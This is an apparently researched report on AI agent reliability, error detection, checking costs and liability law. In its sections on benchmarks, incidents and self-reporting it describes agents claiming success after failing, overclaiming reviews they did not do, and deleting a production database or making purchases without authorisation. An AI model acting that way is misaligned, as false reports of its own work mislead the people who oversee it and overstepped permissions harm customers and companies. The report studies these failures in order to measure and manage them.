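A more fundamental objection is that reliability may stop mattering once agents succeed often enough. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and has no failures to predict. Rabanser and colleagues agree about that extreme case but think agents are far from it. They estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of its failures no longer mattered. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that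 rate.

The number of nines a job needs depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, where a task is worth $100 and costs $11 to run and check, an agent with three nines breaks even when the average failure costs about $89,000, and one with five nines breaks even at about $8.9 million. The estimate is therefore reasonable for an agent that could wipe out a company's records or shut down a factory, but far too strict for most office work.

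Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimism about the trend could be wrong. If reliability kept rising at the same rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, which would make progress much slower, but this is a judgment they cannot confirm with their data.

The tracker also offers some support for the idea that agents become safer as they become more capable. The three agents with the lowest success rates broke a rule on 14% to 33% of tasks, while the three with the highest did so on 1% to 6%. An agent that understands the task better will probably also make fewer wrong charges.

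### How often do failures do damage?

GPT-4o checked each model's work on τ-bench for four kinds of violation: making a change the customer had not authorized, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to check the customer's identity, and giving in to pressure to bend the airline's policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model.

Recent models commit far fewer violations than old ones. In Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a small model from 2024 broke a rule on 33% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so on 6.4%. But the violations that GPT-5.5 did commit were about as bad. Their average severity was 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, compared with 0.58 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The formula then gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of

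1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.962

GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, at 0.968, because it broke a rule on 5.1% of tasks. Its successor, GPT-5.5, succeeded on many more tasks but did not break fewer rules, though one might expect a much more successful model to be safer. The two models' violations differ by fewer than two runs out of 130, which could easily be chance.

These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment, a weakness that the reviewer on PREreview pointed out. A model may misjudge how much harm another model has done. The severity averages are also based on few cases, because the best agents commit so few violations.

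Li and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the records directly. They sorted each model's failures by what mainly went wrong. In most cases, the agent failed to recover after a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. In others, the agent changed a record incorrectly, for instance by updating the wrong customer's file. Agents sometimes reported these attempts as successful. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures in this second group gives the chance that an attempt ends in a wrong change.

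| Model | Success rate | Wrong changes, share of failures | Wrong changes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate, but GPT-5.4 made wrong changes about four times as often. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer wrong changes than GPT-5.4 but also succeeded less often. In 1,000 attempts, it would make about 21 fewer wrong changes and complete about 70 fewer tasks. If other failures cost nothing, GPT-5.4 is the better of the two only when a wrong change costs less than about 3.4 times what a completed task is worth. A refund sent to the wrong customer could easily cost more than that.

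The true rates of damage may be higher, because Li and colleagues put each failure in only one group. An agent that ignored a tool error halfway through a task would count as a tool failure, even if it left the records wrong. The customers and companies were also simulated, so nobody knows how much harm the wrong changes would have done. GDPval is more informative about harm, since experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

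### What are agents doing in real use?

Testers can count errors because they know the right result. In real use, people check only some of an agent's work, so researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to see, such as what agents have the power to do and how often people step in.

The largest such study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, in 80%.

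Claude made these judgments by reading each action along with the instructions and conversation that led to it. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data. In tests on data they could inspect, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But the figures could miss some involvement, because a customer's staff might review an agent's work later, where Claude could not see it.

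The 0.8% figure measures how often agents took actions that could do permanent damage, not how often they made errors. Most of those irreversible actions were presumably correct, and some of the reversible ones were presumably wrong. Even at 0.8% of actions, irreversible actions could occur in a large share of tasks. If they were spread at random, about 21% of tasks with 30 actions would include at least one, as would about 55% of tasks with 100 actions. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, which would make both percentages lower.

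The average also doesn't describe the riskiest uses. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test and undo changes. Agents that take many small steps also count for more in the sample than agents that take a few important ones. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic found small groups of agents that retrieved patients' medical records or installed bug fixes on live websites, and it could not always tell whether a risky action was real or part of a test.

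The study gives a rough indication of how often agents need correcting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops. Roughly a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or make a correction, which would be about 2% to 3% of turns. Some of those interruptions reflect poor instructions rather than the agent's mistakes, and the figure excludes mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

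Experienced users let the agent work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. This gave them more reason to step in midway, so their higher rate does not mean that they got worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is some of the better evidence that more capable agents need less correction in practice, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and staff may have grown more willing to leave the agent alone.

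### What can accidents tell us?

Rabanser and colleagues describe several accidents that show kinds of harm averages miss. In one, from 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database (one in live use) despite instructions not to. It could do this only because its access allowed it. An instruction not to delete something is a much weaker protection than software that makes deletion impossible.

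In another case, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. The user lost the price of the purchase, a small loss compared with a company's database. But the two failures have a similar cause, since each agent could take a consequential step that a person was supposed to control.

A chatbot can cause a loss without taking any action. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket to a family funeral and claim a discount afterward, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. He paid full fare, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The loss from one ticket was small, but a chatbot that misstates a policy may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks.

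Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weaknesses behind such failures before release. They suggest, for instance, that rewording the Replit agent's instructions would have shown whether it still obeyed the ban on deleting the database. Their argument is more convincing for frequent failures than for rare ones. A tester who asked a chatbot about refunds a few dozen times would probably catch a wrong answer that it gives regularly, but five runs of each task would be unlikely to catch a deletion that happens once in several thousand tasks. It is also easier to think of the right test once one knows what went wrong.

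A list of accidents cannot show how often agents go wrong, because it leaves out the tasks that went without an accident. Suppose the number of reported accidents doubles in a year while the number of tasks given to agents grows tenfold. Agents would seem more dangerous, although the accident rate would have fallen by 80%. Such lists also contain little information about small, frequent errors, which can do more damage in total than a few famous disasters, or about how often people doing the same work make similar mistakes.

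The number of reported accidents also depends on who is looking for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a poorly contained security test in the summer of 2026. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A list compiled a month earlier would have contained none of them. Reports rose suddenly because people checked their records, just as hospital units can record more drug errors because their staff are more willing to report them.

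The large AI developers at least keep such records and have a reason to search them. A small business whose agent sends out wrong invoices may never find out, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone. Matias and Zhang point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that about half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments. They want independent reporting that covers these agents as well as the most advanced models.

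## Who notices an agent's errors, and what does checking cost?

Suppose an AI agent makes two mistakes on the same day, and each loses a company $50 a day. It sets a price too low on the website, which a colleague notices that evening. It also enters a wrong tax rate in the invoicing system, which an accountant finds 180 days later. The wrong price costs $50. The wrong tax rate costs $9,000, plus the work of correcting six months of invoices. For mistakes like these,

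cost of the error = loss per day × days until someone notices + cost of repair

The detection rate in the delegation formula counts an error as either caught or missed, so it doesn't reflect how long the error takes to discover. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this delay "feedback latency". It ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from compiling to years for a bad venture capital investment.

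### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An agent's own confidence would be the easiest warning to get if it dropped when the agent was likely to fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after tasks. The agents were overconfident at every stage, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Agents tended to distinguish their successes from their failures better before they started than when they reviewed the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The agents' estimates were most realistic when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs.

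Training can help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating confidence that matches how the task turns out. In one simulated environment, the typical gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This kind of confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person than for catching an error on a task the agent can usually do.

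Agents also report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer service agents told simulated customers with the company's records.

| Type of company | Attempts | Failures | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retailer | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, the agent wrongly told the customer that the job was done. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way may wait weeks before complaining. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result, and someone whose phone still has no signal will probably say so. Advani cautions that one such set of tasks is not enough to show that independent checking caused the difference between telecom and the other tasks.

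More capable agents do not always give better warnings. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer on the same 361 tasks. The weaker agent solved 31.3% of them and reported failure 142 times. The stronger agent solved 80.3% and never reported failure. Its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, so they gave the user almost no information beyond its average success rate. The weaker agent's claims of success were right only 44.9% of the time, but they were more informative because that is well above its 31.3% success rate. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), the newer model Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, compared with 27% and 34% for two versions of an agent based on Claude Opus.

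An agent can also skip work without admitting it in its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In four-fifths of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Software can find these gaps cheaply by comparing the report with a log of the files the agent opened.

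### How well do people check AI's work?

People who check an AI system's work may rely too much on its output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

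A detection rate that low can change whether an agent is worth using. In the earlier example where a missed error costs $5,000, an agent with a 95% success rate earned the company $32 per task when reviewers caught 80% of its errors. If they caught only 45.5%, the company would lose $53 per task.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above a threshold. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgment in 29. Time pressure made the mistakes larger but no more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for US military cadets at West Point.

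These lower figures do not show that reviewers catch over 90% of errors. The pathology figure, for instance, is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The pathologists and cadets also gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to mislead. A company could ask its reviewers to do the same, but checking would then cost nearly as much as doing the work without AI.

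*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers another explanation for the mixed results. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and stronger when paid online participants judged things they knew little about. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts doing familiar work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

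It is less clear whether people relax their checking as errors become rarer. In the mammogram experiment, the AI system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gave radiologists plenty of reason to stay alert, so the results cannot show how they would behave if it were wrong once in 500. The heparin deaths described earlier suggest that vigilance can fade after years without an accident. If it does, a better agent may bring less benefit than expected. Suppose an agent's errors fall from 50 to 25 per 1,000 tasks, but its reviewers become less careful and catch 60% of them instead of 80%. They would miss ten errors per 1,000 tasks, the same number as before.

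Reviewing every task also becomes poor value as errors become rarer, even if reviewers stay alert. At $10 per check and a detection rate of 80%, catching one error costs $250 when the agent fails on 5% of tasks and $2,500 when it fails on 0.5%. If catching an error saves $4,950, as in the earlier example, checking every task costs more than it saves once the failure rate drops below about one in 400. If the company then stops checking every task, the remaining errors will reach customers unless a cheaper method than human review catches them.

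### Can one AI system check another?

AI judges are much cheaper than human reviewers, but fluent language can mislead them. Advani had five models judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks. Given one real success and one false one, the best combination of judge and instructions identified the real one no more than about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were more likely to believe an agent that closed with a confident phrase, whatever it had done. A simple program that had learned which words and phrases accompany false claims scored 83%. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

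Adding a second model as a judge helps less than adding an independent judge would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

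Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of an agent's errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of an agent's errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about 6% (0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09).

| Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
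|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.21 | 29 | 71% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The 0.21 correlation is the average Hossain and colleagues measured among ten judges built from five smaller open models. All of these correlations come from tasks in which the judges chose between responses, and the correlation for catching agents' mistakes could be higher or lower.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer. But among the most capable models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and a different kind of AI judge are also wrong in many of the same places.

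A weaker checker that makes different mistakes can be as useful as a strong one. The correlation between the errors of the leading models and those of the small open models was only 0.07. The leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%. At these rates, two leading models from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of pairs, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. But the leading model and the small one would disagree on 35% of pairs, compared with 11% for the two leading models, so a person would have to settle about three times as many disputes.

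### What can mechanical checks catch?

An agent's confident tone doesn't affect the result of an automated test, but the test catches only the errors its author thought to check for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update had not changed.

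Formal verification goes further than testing. Someone states exactly what a program must do, and a proof checker, itself a small program, confirms each step of a mathematical proof that the program does it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A model that writes a valid proof only one time in ten needs about ten attempts on average, and the failed attempts do no harm.

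Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that made this kind of checking much faster. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company, on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned these tests into statements that no input up to a set size would cause a crash, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes, and the project took a few weeks. Proofs like these used to take experts years. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

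The proofs show that those programs will not crash under the stated conditions, which include a simplified model of the computer. The libraries could still have other bugs. For example, a program that calculates the wrong refund without crashing would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

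Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification services, say that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. In mathematics, the specification can be easy to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem. Nobody has to read every line, because the theorem itself fits on one line and a mathematician can confirm that it is the right one. Writing a specification is harder for a task like handling customers' complaints fairly, which nobody can define in one line.

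Companies can also limit the damage from errors that no check catches. A cap on payments reduces the largest possible loss, and a delay before money leaves the account gives people time to cancel the payment. These measures need not slow an agent down much. In Anthropic's study of real use, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so requiring approval for just those would interrupt few actions.

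A company can often choose whether an agent's actions are reversible. For example, it can let the agent delete files permanently or have it move them to a folder that keeps them for a while. The folder helps only if someone notices a mistake before the files are erased. Suppose people notice half of the remaining wrongly deleted files every ten days. Keeping files for a week would then save 38% of those deleted by mistake, and keeping them for 30 days would save 88%. Storage is cheap, so the longer period is probably worth paying for.

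### Is checking becoming the bottleneck?

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will make work cheap to do much faster than people can make it cheap to check. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency / expert's experience

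A company automates a task if that costs less than a worker's wage, and checks the result if checking fits its budget. Suppose a check costs $100 when mistakes take a month to surface, and the company will pay up to $300. It will check work whose mistakes surface within three months. If its reviewers had half the experience at the same wage, the limit would fall to six weeks. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, where companies are tempted to use agents without checking their work.

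In the model, this zone grows for two reasons. More computing power lets agents do more tasks. Automation also takes over the routine work that gives junior employees experience, so eventually fewer experts can check the agents' work. Companies could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to create false confidence.

Much of this is assumption. The formula makes the cost of checking proportional to the delay, even when the check itself takes minutes, because the reviewer remains responsible until the result is known. That seems reasonable for an investment but less so for a translation. Catalini and colleagues also assume a large penalty for using AI to check AI. The correlations between AI judges are evidence that a penalty exists, but they don't establish its size. As evidence that junior workers are losing opportunities to build expertise, Catalini and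 colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure measures employment, and the effect on expertise may take years to appear.

There is better evidence that checking is already expensive compared with doing the work. In OpenAI's GDPval study, running GPT-5 on a task cost 76 cents, while having a professional review the result cost $86. A shortage of reviewers has also held up work on software security. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 22, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those as real. Repairs were also slow, with only 97 fixes adopted by then.

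The main reply to Catalini and colleagues is that AI also lowers the cost of checking. Kleppmann makes the general case, and the proofs for 123 libraries are a strong example. In the model, a proof checker can cut feedback latency from years to the time it takes to run. The penalty for shared blind spots should not apply to it either, because it follows fixed rules rather than learning from the same data as the agent. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could let people check more, so the disagreement is largely about how much valuable work such tools can cover. These tools already cover a growing part of software and mathematics, where people can often specify a correct result exactly. They help much less with a hiring decision or a business strategy, where nobody can write the specification and a mistake may take years to show.

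## Who pays when an AI agent makes a costly error?

A company that uses an AI agent does not always pay for the agent's mistakes. If an agent emails a customer's medical records to a stranger, most of the harm falls on the customer. That harm costs the company money only if it has to compensate the customer or chooses to. Liability law therefore helps determine whose accounts show the cost of an error.

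Who pays for an error can also change whether an agent seems worth using. In the earlier example, the company catches 80% of errors, and each missed one does $5,000 of damage. Suppose the company pays only $500 of that, and other people bear the remaining $4,500.

| | Counting only what the company pays | Counting all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed error | $500 | $5,000 |
| Average cost of a failure (*K*) | $140 | $1,040 |
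| Break-even success rate | 63% | 92% |
| Value per task if the agent succeeds 80% of the time | $41 | −$139 |

The company gains $41 per task, but each task costs other people $180 on average. A manager who calculated error cost from only the company's own losses would correctly conclude that the agent was a good investment for the company.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm have to pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under the Learned Hand rule, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution and

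cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company's agent has a 4% chance each year of sending customers' private files to the wrong people, which would do $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $8,000 a year. Having an employee confirm each outgoing file would cost $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $6,000 a year, so the company is negligent if it skips that step. Having a lawyer read every message for $50,000 a year could prevent at most another $2,000 of harm a year, so the company can reasonably skip it.

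Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. This gives it the same reason to have an employee confirm the files, and it still has no reason to hire the lawyer. But the company now bears the remaining $2,000 a year of expected harm, which customers bear under negligence.

The liability rule can determine whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns $4,500 a year before the costs of precaution and errors. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only for the precaution and makes $1,500. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the errors and lose $500, so it would stop using the agent. Stopping is the better result in this example because precaution and errors together cost more than the agent earns.

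Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but the rule depends on how likely a harm is and how large it would be. These are also the components of error cost, and a capability score includes neither. A company that has never measured them will find it hard to show that it was careful. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may regard an AI system's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Victims, for their part, usually have to identify what the company should have done differently, which is hard when they may know nothing about how its agent works.

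### What does the EU's new directive cover?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own brand. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the product, for example because they failed to provide a security update (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025).

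The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer therefore does not have to pay for every mistake its product makes. A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect, and courts have not yet decided what error rate people can reasonably expect from an AI agent.

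Proving a defect in an AI model could be very difficult, so the directive lets courts presume some of these points. Freeman and colleagues describe three situations:

- If the damage results from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, a court may presume that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, a court may presume that the defect caused it.
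- If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence, a court may presume a defect, causation or both. The victim must still show that what the court presumes is likely.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a lot for AI, because a developer might use it for a strange failure that no existing test would have revealed. Countries may decide whether to keep the defense, and most of those that have published their plans are keeping it, though Finland is an exception.

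The directive also leaves out many of the losses that office agents are likely to cause. It covers injuries, psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of data not used for work. ActuIA points out that it does not cover lost money. If an agent pays a supplier $12,000 instead of $1,200, or deletes a company's customer database, the company cannot use the directive to recover its loss.

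Each EU member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer, found the 27 states at very different stages.

| Stage in summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps only | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

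Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4. Because the directive does not apply directly, a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8. It is less clear how that date applies to a model that its developer keeps updating.

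In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out by making negligence claims over harm from AI easier to win. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so people with claims outside the Product Liability Directive still depend on each country's ordinary rules and usually have to prove fault.

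### Can a company blame its AI?

Courts have mostly refused to let companies disown what their AI systems tell customers. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024, in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a funeral discount after traveling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

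The tribunal awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Few people would go to a tribunal over that amount. If only one misled customer in a hundred did, Air Canada would pay about 1% of what the chatbot's mistake cost its customers.

In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further and held Google directly liable for AI-written search summaries that had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made the connection (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected its defense that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, relates the case to an old distinction between carriers, such as phone companies, which are not liable for what people say over their lines, and publishers, which are liable for what they choose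 to print.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American court was more sympathetic to a similar defense. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and had worked to reduce them. The journalist had also neither believed nor published the claim, so Walters had suffered no real damage. The Munich publishers were in a worse position, since anyone searching for them could see the false summary.

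These cases were about false statements, and the law on agents that take actions is less developed. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question of who pays when an agent harms consumers as still wide open. One answer comes from the older law of agency, under which people who act through someone else are often responsible for what that person does. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its employees with software.

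The company that sold the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a rejected job applicant sued Workday for discrimination over the software it sells to employers for screening applicants. A federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that a vendor may not be able to leave all the responsibility to its customers, though it did not establish that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

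The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from AI, and states have acted piecemeal. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care. However, legislators dropped liability provisions from the AI safety law that California passed in 2025, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

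Some laws require a precaution instead of making someone pay for harm. California's No Robo Bosses Act, now signed into law, bans employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the basis of an automated decision. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), employers who rely mainly on an automated system for such a decision must have a person corroborate its output. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that a person assigned to check an AI system's output may simply accept it.

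### What do invented citations cost?

Courts have had the most practice at penalizing AI errors in court filings. Lawyers and people representing themselves have cited cases that an AI system made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about such filings, which contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, about two-thirds of the cases were from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

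The penalties vary a great deal:

- In Delaware, a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, as reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.
- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in Canada.
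- In New York, a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The New York order moved a cost from the people who had to find the errors to the person who should have prevented them. A $3,000 sanction might not cover the time that a judge and the opposing lawyers spend on a brief full of invented cases. For a penalty to make a careless lawyer bear the full expected harm, it also has to allow for the errors that nobody catches:

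penalty = harm ÷ chance that someone catches the error

If each false citation does $10,000 of harm and courts catch half of them, the penalty for each one caught would have to average $20,000 for the expected penalty to equal the harm. Nobody knows what share courts actually catch. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not try to track every fake citation. Besides fines, the risk of losing clients or a license can also deter lawyers.

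Charlotin recorded 462 new cases in the first quarter of this year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise, because some cases seem to be added late. The database grew from 2,184 cases on October 10 (Vaquill, 2026) to 2,334 by late November, but it listed only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be older. Even so, a decline while more lawyers are using AI would suggest that the error rate has fallen considerably. More capable models probably account for much of that drop, though penalties and publicity may also have made lawyers more careful.

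### How contracts shift the loss

When a company buys an agent from a vendor, the contract usually decides which of them pays for a mistake. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about what the customer paid over the past year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Under such a contract, if an agent that costs $6,000 a year deletes $100,000 worth of data, the customer can recover at most $6,000. The customer bears the other $94,000, which is part of the agent's error cost but never appears in the vendor's accounts.

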